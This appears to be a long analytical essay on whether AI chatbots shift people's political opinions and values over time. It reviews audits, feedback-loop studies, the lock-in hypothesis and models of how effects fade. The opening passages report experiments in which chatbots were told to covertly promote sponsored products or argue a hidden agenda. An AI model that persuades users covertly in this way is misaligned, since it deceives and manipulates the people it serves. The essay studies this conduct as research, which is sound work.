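A shopping experiment suggests that concealment reduces persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. When the researchers told the model to hide its persuasive intent, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored product. More than half did so when the model promoted the products openly, even if they knew about the promotion in advance. A model that has to avoid notice probably can't argue very forcefully. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. If covert arguments are weaker than overt ones, more than 9% of Kalla's participants would have encountered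 a covert argument.

Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, while the effect of a covert argument in the second week had another six weeks to fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, a chatbot arguing for a pro-immigration policy moved participants by 0.363 scale points immediately and 0.206 five weeks later, so 57% of the effect remained. Fading at that speed would explain only a small part of a tenfold difference.

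### What ChatGPT told voters

Kalla's covert chatbot had a hidden agenda, which ordinary chatbots are not supposed to have. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT in the last four days before the midterms to find out what voters hear from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted a set of political questions through each participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. One question came from a voter who cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race.

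ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 responses to requests for voting advice, according to two AI models from different companies that judged the answers. It normally set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. In the experiments, by contrast, the model argues for one side throughout.

When Princeton CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election, with 167 users, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), usually a Democrat. The recommendations were equally common with memory on and off. The questions were now in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), and the researchers could not tell whether the wording or the end of the election explained the change.

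The recommendations came too late to affect the vote, but they show how easily this restraint can lapse. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The researchers cannot show that this change caused the new recommendations. Still, the audits support the view that everyday influence is small only while chatbots remain this cautious, which depends largely on the companies that run them.

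The audits also give a rough idea of how often people discuss politics with chatbots. At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them from past conversations. Judging by its replies, 41% of participants in the first audit had discussed political subjects with it, and 50% in the second. These shares may be too high, since the audit had just put political questions through the same accounts. Princeton CITP also cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election-related information, depending on the wording of the question. Even so, politics as a whole is not a rare subject, although any single economic policy may be.

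### Influence without a persuader

In a paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Shu, Karell and colleagues found that a chatbot's default summaries of history moved readers' opinions slightly, although nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. This finding challenges the assumption behind the argument from exposure, that influence requires a persuasive conversation. A person who asks for a summary of a strike or a protest movement wants information rather than a debate, but the account she gets may still emphasize some facts over others.

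If ordinary answers carry a slant, getting people to see it is much less of an obstacle, because they seek these answers out. People also encounter AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Princeton CITP notes that 65% of Americans report seeing AI-generated summaries in search results at least sometimes. Reading AI-written text is moderately less persuasive than talking with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Those messages were written to persuade, so an ordinary summary would presumably have less effect.

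In the first Princeton audit, switching memory on moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A slant like this would tend to reinforce people's existing views and push the two parties apart, with little effect on the population's average. The shift was also small and inconsistent. With memory on, an answer was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time, but at least a point further away 14% of the time.

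A slant that everyone receives could shift average opinion. On the news questions common to both audits, ChatGPT's answers averaged −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it, on a scale from −3 (strongly favors the Democratic side) to +3 (strongly favors the Republican side). This slant is much larger than the effect of memory, which was about a tenth of a point. An accurate answer about the effects of tariffs, for example, may be unwelcome to one party, so the slant is not necessarily a bias. AI judges also produced the ratings, and the audits did not test whether ChatGPT's answers changed anyone's opinion.

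Supporters of this reply add that small effects may accumulate over years of use, if they last or keep recurring faster than they fade. Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this, because covert arguments could build up over eight weeks and the total effect was still only 0.034 standard deviations. But his chatbot intervened on only one policy, while a default slant could affect answers on hundreds of subjects, including many on which users have no opinion yet.

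### Beyond one policy and eight weeks

Kalla's conclusion is about democracies, for which weeks and months are often the right timescale. An election campaign lasts about that long, and whether a covert chatbot could swing one is an important question. His experiment is stronger evidence on that question than experiments that assign people to conversations. Extending his result to long-term value change requires assuming much more.

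Anyone who uses a short experiment to predict long-term influence has to assume that eight weeks of use resembles eight years. Someone who has relied on a chatbot since school may trust it more, and ask it about more parts of her life, than a participant who received one for a study. Familiarity could also make people better at noticing a slant. An eight-week experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

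The choice of subject is an even greater limitation. An economic policy suits a study of political persuasion, but people can easily go weeks without mentioning one. Values often come up in more personal questions, such as whether to move away from an aging parent for a better job or how strict to be with a teenager. People who ask a chatbot for advice on such matters already want it, so the chatbot doesn't need to win their attention. Simon's bottleneck may therefore limit AI's influence most in political campaigns and least in personal advice. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues used personal dilemmas like these, and discussing them with a chatbot shifted people's answers about their values, although only briefly.

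Kalla's participants were also adults who already had a view, and his chatbot always argued against it. That is a demanding test, since Simon considers changing a settled view the hardest step. The test provides little evidence about people forming a view for the first time, as children and teenagers do on most questions.

Finally, Kalla measured attitudes to a policy rather than values, and either can change without the other. Teng and colleagues came closer to measuring values by using moral scenarios, but they assigned people to a persuasive chatbot, so they did not study ordinary use. A direct test of AI's everyday influence on values would need to combine ordinary use with a measure of values, which neither experiment did.

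## The case that no short experiment can measure mutual change between people and AI

Companies keep replacing their chatbots, and they build new versions partly from what people have written and how people have rated earlier answers. A drug that passes a trial, by contrast, is still the same molecule thirty years later, and the patients who take it don't alter its chemistry. A persuasion experiment captures neither the replacement of models nor people's influence on them, because it tests one model with fixed instructions. Even a study with tens of thousands of participants is almost certainly too small to affect how the next model turns out.

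People who hold the third view accept the measured effects. They argue that people and AI systems change each other over decades, and that the long-run result depends on both influences, while an experiment measures only the AI's effect on people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, in which repeated cycles of choice, feedback and adaptation produce a trajectory "which no one-shot experiment can observe." A bigger sample or a later follow-up would not solve this problem, because the model would still not change during the experiment.

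### How each side changes the other

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it written by people, and then adjust it using people's judgments about which answers are better. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that models pick up human values at both stages. The model then influences what its users think and write, and developers later train new models on those users' text and ratings.

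Suppose a popular chatbot tends to discuss career decisions in terms of personal achievement. Some users start to think this way, write about their own lives in the same terms and give high ratings to answers that do the same. The next model, trained on their writing and ratings, would put even more weight on achievement. Or users might find the advice cold and give it low ratings, and the next model would say more about family. An experiment with the first chatbot could accurately measure its effect on users without showing which of these would happen.

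Influence can run both ways within a single conversation too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studies this and notes that researchers know little about how users shift a chatbot's stance. Most persuasion experiments limit such shifts by instructing the model to argue for one side.

Models also change for reasons unrelated to their users' values, such as new features or safety rules. During the twelve months of chat records that Qiu and colleagues analyzed, the site moved twice to a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and twice to a newer version of GPT-4. At that pace, each model family would go through about 60 replacements in thirty years. The differences between versions can matter a great deal. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost always refused a task that other models carried out. A forecast may therefore rely on an estimate from a model that is no longer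 in use.

### A toy model of mutual change

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much the neglected direction can matter. Let *v* be the average weight that people give to personal freedom over tradition, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let *a* be the weight implied by an AI system's answers. At each step, people move a share α of the distance towards the AI, and the AI moves a share β of the distance towards people:

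new *v* = *v* + α(*a* − *v*)

new *a* = *a* + β(*v* − *a*)

If at least one share is above zero and both are small, the two positions draw together until they meet. To find the meeting point, consider the sum β*v* + α*a*. In each step its first part changes by αβ(*a* − *v*) and its second part by αβ(*v* − *a*), so the changes cancel and the sum stays constant. With starting positions *v*₀ and *a*₀, both sides therefore end at:

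(β*v*₀ + α*a*₀) / (α + β)

Let people start at 40 and the AI at 60, with α = 0.02. The table shows people's average for three values of β.

| β | After 1 step | After 10 steps | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 43.7 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 50 |
| 0.18 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42 |

A short experiment observes the first step, in which people move 0.4 points out of a possible 20, giving α = 0.02 in every row. Yet people end up adopting the AI's position completely in the first row and hardly changing in the last. Even after ten steps, the first two rows differ by only 0.3 points, although their end points are 10 points apart.

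The experiment is still informative, because a convincing finding that AI has no influence on people (α = 0) would mean, within this model, that they stay at 40 whatever the value of β. In this model, an AI that adapts to people also moves them less than one that doesn't adapt, contrary to the common assumption that feedback must increase AI's influence.

That result depends on the AI simply copying people. If it exaggerates what it learns from them, feedback can push both people and the AI to more extreme positions than either started with.

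### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found exaggeration of this kind in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, with each group shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

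The researchers then used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns to classify images from examples. When they tested it on new faces, it labeled them "more sad" 65% of the time, which is 15 points above an even split, compared with 3 points in the answers it was trained on.

Another 50 people did the task alone and then with this network. On every trial they gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they could not have been copying its response to the faces in front of them. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3% on average with the AI, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials, because they had learned the network's bias toward that answer.

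When people took the network's place, participants who had studied other people's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original group. The people who then saw those answers showed no significant change from baseline. Participants switched their answers in about 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% with a person. Further versions of the experiment with false labels suggested that both the network's stronger bias and people's trust in AI contributed to the effect.

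The network exaggerated the lean in the human answers because those answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean added, it reproduced the lean exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it chose "more sad" every time, since the lean was the only pattern that helped it predict the answers. People's answers about values are also often inconsistent. A model that learned to always give the most popular answer could make a view held by 53% of people look unanimous, although developers train language models differently from this small network.

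Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, which depicted White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. But the loop can also correct mistakes, as it did in a task about moving dots, where an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate.

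These results show that an AI can pick up a human bias, strengthen it and pass it on to other people. But the loop ran only once, because nobody trained another network on the last group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the changed judgments last. Participants' initial bias in the practice trials had faded by later blocks, before they interacted with the AI, which suggests that people can correct some errors through experience. It is less clear what would correct a drift in values, because people disagree about the right answer.

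### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that ongoing feedback between people and language models may produce "lock-in". They use the term for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away.

They first use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In the model, 100 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes her own imperfect measurements and consults an AI that combines everybody's estimates. She treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI then absorbs her excessive confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

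Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Otherwise, everyone's private measurements eventually prevail. With 100 people, trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. By the same formula, a million users would reach the threshold with trust of only 0.001 in each direction, but Qiu and colleagues note that the weight given to each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so large numbers don't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users, would also make lock-in less likely. The proof concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies more directly to factual beliefs than to values.

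#### Simulated users

Next, the researchers simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. Each person held an opinion on a topic from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round, each person consulted an "authority" that was played by the same model and had read everyone's opinions. On each of the four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion.

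Real people may not converge so readily. The simulated people were all copies of one model, they had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topic. Experiments that include humans also give some reason to expect less convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarized in mixed groups.

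Simulations can still identify possibilities worth checking. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) modeled human thinking, data quality and model capability together, and found that growing reliance on AI could tip the system into a state with little diversity. Whether this happens in reality depends on how strong the links between people and models are.

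#### Real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the bottom and broad categories at the top. Users' messages count as more diverse when two concepts picked from them at random share only a very broad category rather than a narrow one. The main analysis kept only the concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

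The researchers then looked for sudden bends in the diversity trend on the dates when the site switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so they should not bend the trend on exactly those dates. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches with enough data to test.

The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the bends only reflected a change in who used the site. All six estimates linked new versions to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = .07). The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

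Even a clear drop would support only part of the hypothesis. People may change what they ask simply because a new version writes in a different style or handles different tasks well. The data also do not show that users' earlier messages caused the new version to behave differently, which is the other half of the loop. The topics of someone's messages are also not the same as her values, since she could stop asking a chatbot about religion and remain just as devout.

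### Culture as something both sides produce

In the toy model, people and AI can move only along a fixed scale, but societies also come up with new values and new versions of old ones. The account in *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) allows for this. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and it divides cultural change into variation (new ideas appear), transmission (people learn them from others) and selection (some ideas spread while others die out).

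AI systems can take part in all three. They produce new combinations of ideas, teach people who ask them questions, and rank what people see online. People in turn compare AI systems, modify them and abandon the ones they don't like, so these systems are also subject to cultural selection. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same point and treats human preferences as one of the forces that shape machine behavior.

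The board game Go is Brinkmann and colleagues' clearest example. The quality of professional players' moves barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied some of the program's ideas, but they also developed moves unlike earlier human play or the program's own. A study of whether players would copy a given AlphaGo move could not have predicted these new moves.

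Go has a score, however, so players can see which ideas work. Without a recognizable advantage, an AI's contribution may die out quickly. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solution to a problem, yet the people who learned from them did not adopt it. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, reports that machine-discovered strategies can last in human groups, provided that people can learn them and pass them on and that the strategies are visibly successful. A new way of ranking freedom against security would rarely succeed so visibly. It might spread because it was popular or fitted existing customs, which makes it harder to predict whether it would last.

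### Whether the view can be tested

Critics can object that a theory about decades of mutual influence predicts nothing because it fits every outcome. If people's values moved towards those of AI systems, its supporters could say that AI had influenced people, and if they didn't, that the AI had adapted.

Researchers can test each step of the loop, though the objection partly applies to vague claims about coevolution. Models should change when the feedback used to train them changes, and people's judgments should then respond to the changed models. If new models barely responded to their users' values, β would be close to zero and an important part of the argument would fail.

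Researchers could also test several turns of the loop together. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized trials with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers, and they note that AI companies could run larger trials with their own users. Researchers could go further by giving separate communities their own copies of a model, retraining some copies every week on their community's feedback, and leaving the others unchanged. A difference between the two sets of communities would be an effect of the loop.

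The claim that no short experiment can measure mutual change is too strong if taken literally. Existing persuasion experiments don't retrain the model on participants' responses, but a trial that did might last only a few months. It would still show little about children who grow up with AI or about models that don't exist yet.

### Joining separate experiments

A more ambitious reply is that researchers can estimate α in one experiment and β in another, then combine them in a model, without needing to observe the whole loop. Engineers predict how a bridge will behave from tests on its parts, and social scientists could try something similar.

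Törnberg and colleagues made a serious attempt to find out whether political differences among users could make AI models diverge. An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans had found that party identity predicted which AI model people chose. To study how users affect models, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other's from 90% Republicans. Across three model families, the paired copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

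The researchers converted these shifts into an update rate that plays the role of β. It was about 0.017 to 0.019 with gentle training and 0.038 to 0.070 with stronger training. If we keep α at 0.02 in the toy model, people end up at about 51 with the lowest of these rates and 44 with the highest. So even rough estimates of the second link can narrow the range of outcomes considerably.

This calculation assumes that a step means the same thing for people and AI, which may not be true. In the work of Törnberg and colleagues, a step is an abstract cycle of feedback with no fixed length in days or years. If people took ten steps for each retraining of the model, a β of 0.070 would fall to roughly 0.007 per human step, and the end point would move from 44 to about 55. To combine the two experiments, researchers would need to know how much people change between model updates. They would also need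 to measure people and AI on the same scale, which is harder for values than for survey questions with a fixed list of answers.

The rates would also have to stay stable or change predictably. People who grow up with chatbots may have a different α from today's adults, and companies can alter β directly by changing how they use feedback. In a small test by Törnberg and colleagues, with one run per condition, the paired models disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the general population.

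Finally, the combined model has to include every link that matters. Törnberg and colleagues fed their estimates into a simulation of 5,000 users who chose among four AI models, which adapted to their audiences. The users' political positions never changed, whereas persuasion experiments let people change and hold the AI fixed. The gaps between the simulated models grew or shrank depending on how sensitive users were to political differences, but the researchers did not test whether users would notice and respond to the particular differences that feedback had created.

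Leaving out even a weak force can greatly change where the model ends up. Suppose developers in the toy model also pull the AI slightly back towards 60 after each update, perhaps under a company policy. Nothing in the model pulls people back towards 40, so both sides eventually end at 60, even with β = 0.18. This can take hundreds of steps, and people's average would stay close to the original model's prediction of 42 for a long time. If upbringing, religion or friends also kept pulling people towards 40, the end point would move again. Researchers would therefore need to check a joined model against changes it wasn't built to fit, such as how the next few generations of AI systems and their users move.

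## How fast effects fade and what months can say about decades

In the toy model, people who move towards an AI stay there unless another force pulls them back. In most experiments on political opinions, the average effect of a conversation shrinks within weeks. The implications of these studies for the next generation therefore depend on whether the effect stops shrinking before it disappears, and on how often people have another conversation before the effect of the last one wears off.

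### The ten-month follow-up

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far is the September 2026 survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, which participants answered a median of ten months after the conversation in the first two studies and five months in the third. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

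The estimate that the AI retained 14% of its immediate effect is imprecise. If we treat the immediate effect as exact, the confidence interval for the share retained runs from about 3% to 26%. Human persuaders retained 5% of theirs, but their interval also reaches 26%, so the study doesn't establish that AI's influence fades more slowly than a person's. It does give a reason to doubt that AI's influence fades faster. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that one might have expected faster fading, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to look for flaws in an argument, and changes of mind that involve little scrutiny tend not to last.

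The fourth study measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect. The conversation raised donations on the day, but there is no sign that it made people more generous in general, as a change in values would.

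Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate results, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis.

### Why conspiracy beliefs faded less than policy opinions

The drop in conspiracy beliefs had hardly faded after two months, but more than half of the effect of conversations about British policy was gone after one month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about 34% of the effect on American voters remained after 41 days.

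Corrections of fact can fade within months. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), some participants discussed common myths with an AI tutor and others read a textbook account. The tutor had the larger effect at first, but more of its effect had disappeared after two months, and the two groups had moved closer together. Both still believed the myths less than a control group did. This result counts against the explanation that corrections of fact last and arguments about policy don't. That explanation is plausible because someone who has learned that a piece of evidence was fake has no reason to unlearn it, whereas she has to weigh the case for a tax against other considerations whenever the tax comes up.

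How much thought people give a message may explain more about how long its effect lasts. In *How Quickly We Forget*, a study of American campaign ads, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) explain why changes that people have thought through tend to last. Some people judge a message as they receive it and store the updated judgment, which can outlast their memory of the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so the effect disappears as they forget the message. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth changed opinions. Three weeks later, most of the change had gone, except among the few participants who most enjoyed thinking hard.

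Hill and colleagues report that several techniques often made persuasion last longer in older laboratory studies, including requiring people to write out their reactions. This may be part of why the conspiracy participants, who wrote down their reasons before the chatbot answered, kept their new view. But no experiment has varied the effort people put into a conversation with an AI and then measured the effect months later.

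Dispositions may also fade differently from opinions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* found no detectable fading after 14 days in the gain in intellectual humility described earlier, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the gain could have shrunk or grown by about half.

### Two measurements and many possible curves

To get from ten months to thirty years, a forecaster has to assume a curve. Suppose the AI effect was 12.9 points at month 0 and 1.9 points at month 10 (a simplification, since some participants answered after five months). With *t* as the number of months since the conversation, all of these curves pass through both points:

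exponential decay: 12.9 × 0.826^*t*

power law: 12.9 × (1 + *t*)^−0.8

leveling off: 1.9 + 11 × 0.3^*t*

Under exponential decay, people lose the same share of the remaining effect every month, here about 17%. Under a power law, that share starts high and shrinks over time. The last curve treats 1.9 points as permanent and the other 11 as fading quickly. The 0.3 is arbitrary, because any number small enough to make those 11 points vanish by month 10 would fit equally well.

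| Curve | Month 1 | Month 10 | Year 5 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Power law | 7.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leveling off | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

After thirty years, the effect of the conversation is practically zero, a tenth of a point or 1.9 points, depending on the row. The ten-month result is also uncertain, and given its confidence interval, the permanent effect in the last row could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

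Other studies can help to choose between the curves, because the curves differ widely at one month. Exponential decay leaves 83% of the immediate effect, the power law leaves 57%, and the curve that levels off leaves 40%. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% remained after a month, which is closest to the curve that levels off. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* found 57% after five weeks, which is closer to the power law. Exponential decay fits both results poorly. An exponential curve that passed through 39% at one month would leave a thousandth of a point at ten months, far below the range that Hackenburg and colleagues found. These studies used different models, questions and participants, so joining their results into one curve is only a rough check. It suggests that the effect falls steeply at first and then much more slowly, but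 it can't show whether the slow decline ever stops.

Researchers are similarly uncertain about how fast the effects of campaign ads fade. Hill and colleagues linked daily records of ads in the 2000 presidential election to surveys of voters. They estimated that an ad's effect had a half-life of 11 days using an exponential curve, but 2 days using a power law on the same data. Curves that fell steeply and then flattened fitted slightly better. Depending on the curve, about 5% to 10% of an ad's effect remained after six weeks.

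Psychologists have argued about the shape of the forgetting curve for more than a century. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 curves to 210 published sets of memory data and found it difficult to distinguish between the best four. Averell and Heathcote, in *The form of the forgetting curve and the fate of memories*, tested people's recall at intervals from one minute to 28 days. All their analyses suggested that recall levels off above chance, and they concluded that people had stored some of the material more or less permanently. This makes it plausible that part of a persuasion effect lasts too, but 28 days is a short time from which to infer permanence, and remembering something is different from agreeing with it.

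The shape of an average can also mislead. If the change halves every two weeks in half of the participants and every year in the rest, each person follows an exponential curve. But the average drops quickly and then seems to flatten, because after a few months nearly all of the remaining effect is in the slow group. The 1.9 points at ten months could mean that everyone kept a seventh of their change, or that one person in seven kept all of it.

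A later follow-up would help only somewhat. At two years, the three curves predict effects of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9 points. Reliably distinguishing the last two would require roughly five times the 2,782 returning participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed.

### Repeated conversations

People who use chatbots usually come back, so the effect of one conversation thirty years later is less important than the effect of thirty years of conversations. Suppose that ordinary use moves people by 1 point a month, always in the same direction, and that 82.6% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month, as it does on the exponential curve. If *T* is the total just after each month's addition, then:

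new *T* = 0.826*T* + 1

The total stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition, so that 0.174*T* = 1 and *T* is about 5.7 points. It gets nine-tenths of the way there within a year. If the conversations stopped, half of the total would fade in less than four months.

The other two curves give very different totals.

| How each month's point fades | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
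|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Power law | 3.8 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Leveling off | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54 |

The curve with the smallest total after one year has by far the largest after thirty, because a permanent seventh of a point every month adds up without limit. The 54-point total is not a realistic forecast, since a person who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 40. But a remainder that is barely measurable after one conversation could become the most important part of the effect over decades.

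All of these totals depend on the invented figure of 1 point a month, which may be too high for any single question. Kalla's covert chatbot shifted answers to a two-option policy question by 1 percentage point over eight weeks. Under exponential decay, two monthly additions of about 0.55 points each would produce that shift, and if they continued, the total would settle at about 3 points.

The calculation also assumes that the hundredth conversation moves people as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. Data from *Talk2AI* (2026) could help answer it. In that study, 770 Italian adults took part in four waves of persuasive conversations and reported after each session how far it had persuaded them. A convincing test needs many participants because it has to measure the extra effect of later conversations. If that effect is half the size of the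 first conversation's, detecting it takes about four times as many people.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged the accuracy of news items with and without a persuasive AI over four weeks. They were much more accurate with the AI, but their unaided accuracy on new items declined from session to session. The researchers suspect that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness was partly responsible. The study tested skill, not opinion, so it shows only that the effects of repeated sessions don't automatically accumulate.

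People may also lose interest in a chatbot as they get used to it (habituation). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through a month of regular conversations. In the first session, participants found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones, but this difference disappeared when averaged over the whole month. The finding is about enjoyment, and a chatbot that people find dull might still persuade them. But people who lose interest will probably talk to it less, which would shrink the monthly addition.

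The remaining assumption is that nobody argues the other side. In elections somebody nearly always does, and Hill and colleagues note that most ads cancel out other ads. They also provide some of the best evidence on accumulation outside the laboratory. They estimated the effect of a candidate running twice as many ads as the opponent for six weeks. In the presidential election, the ads from the last week contributed about as much to the final result as those from the previous five weeks combined. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, they found no evidence that an ad's effect lasted longer than about five days, so the effects could hardly accumulate.

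Hill and colleagues conclude that a short-lived effect becomes long-term if the communication that causes it is continuous. This weakens the argument that AI can't change a population's values because its effects fade. If chatbots slanted their answers the same way for thirty years, each month's conversations would restore whatever effect had faded since the month before. But the slant would have to persist through dozens of model updates, and people would have to hear little that opposed it.

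### Predicting an outcome that nobody has seen

Medical researchers often can't wait for the result they care about. A cancer trial may use tumor size as a surrogate outcome, a short-term measurement used in place of survival. A persuasion researcher might similarly hope to use opinions after one month to predict values after thirty years.

Companies that test changes to their products routinely do something like this. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company uses the short-run effect on some measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as its estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure. Anyone who forecasts a conversation's influence by multiplying its initial effect by a retention share is using an autosurrogate. The accuracy of the forecast depends on the conversion factor, and nobody has one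 for predicting effects thirty years later.

In 1989 Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. Let *A* be the treatment a person receives, *S* the short-term outcome, *Y* the long-term outcome and *X* what we knew about the person beforehand. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the criterion is:

*A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know". So once we know a person's background and her opinion after one month, learning whether she talked to the chatbot must not improve our prediction of her values in thirty years. Any effect the conversation has on her later values must show up in the opinion she gives after a month.

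One short-term measurement will rarely capture that much, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. They estimate a formula that predicts long-term outcomes from short-term ones, using data from a past population in which researchers observed both. They then apply it to every participant in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

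Athey and colleagues showed that, for a job-training program in California, the method could have estimated the effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months to compare a surrogate index with the actual revenue from customers. From the second month on, they could not distinguish the index's estimates of the effect from the true ones. But decisions based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. Short-term results can therefore help predict long-term ones, but only after someone has learned from past cases how the two are related.

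The index works only if three conditions hold. The researchers must have assigned the treatment at random or adjusted for every relevant difference between the groups, Prentice's criterion must hold, and the link between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the past population as in the new one. Persuasion experiments meet the first condition, but the other two are much harder to satisfy when studying how AI affects values.

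*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains two ways Prentice's criterion can fail. First, something unmeasured may influence both the short-term and long-term outcomes. People's opinions at 20 probably predict their values at 50, but largely because family and temperament shape both. A chatbot that shifts an opinion by 5 points doesn't change family or temperament, so a formula learned from such data would overestimate the chatbot's long-term effect. Second, the treatment may affect the long-term outcome by a route that the short-term measurements miss. For example, AI might change someone's values through her children's school without changing her answers to this month's survey.

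Because of these failures, a treatment can even improve the short-term outcome while worsening the long-term one, which is called the surrogate paradox. For example, a chatbot that argued aggressively might persuade people for a month but leave them suspicious of its views for years.

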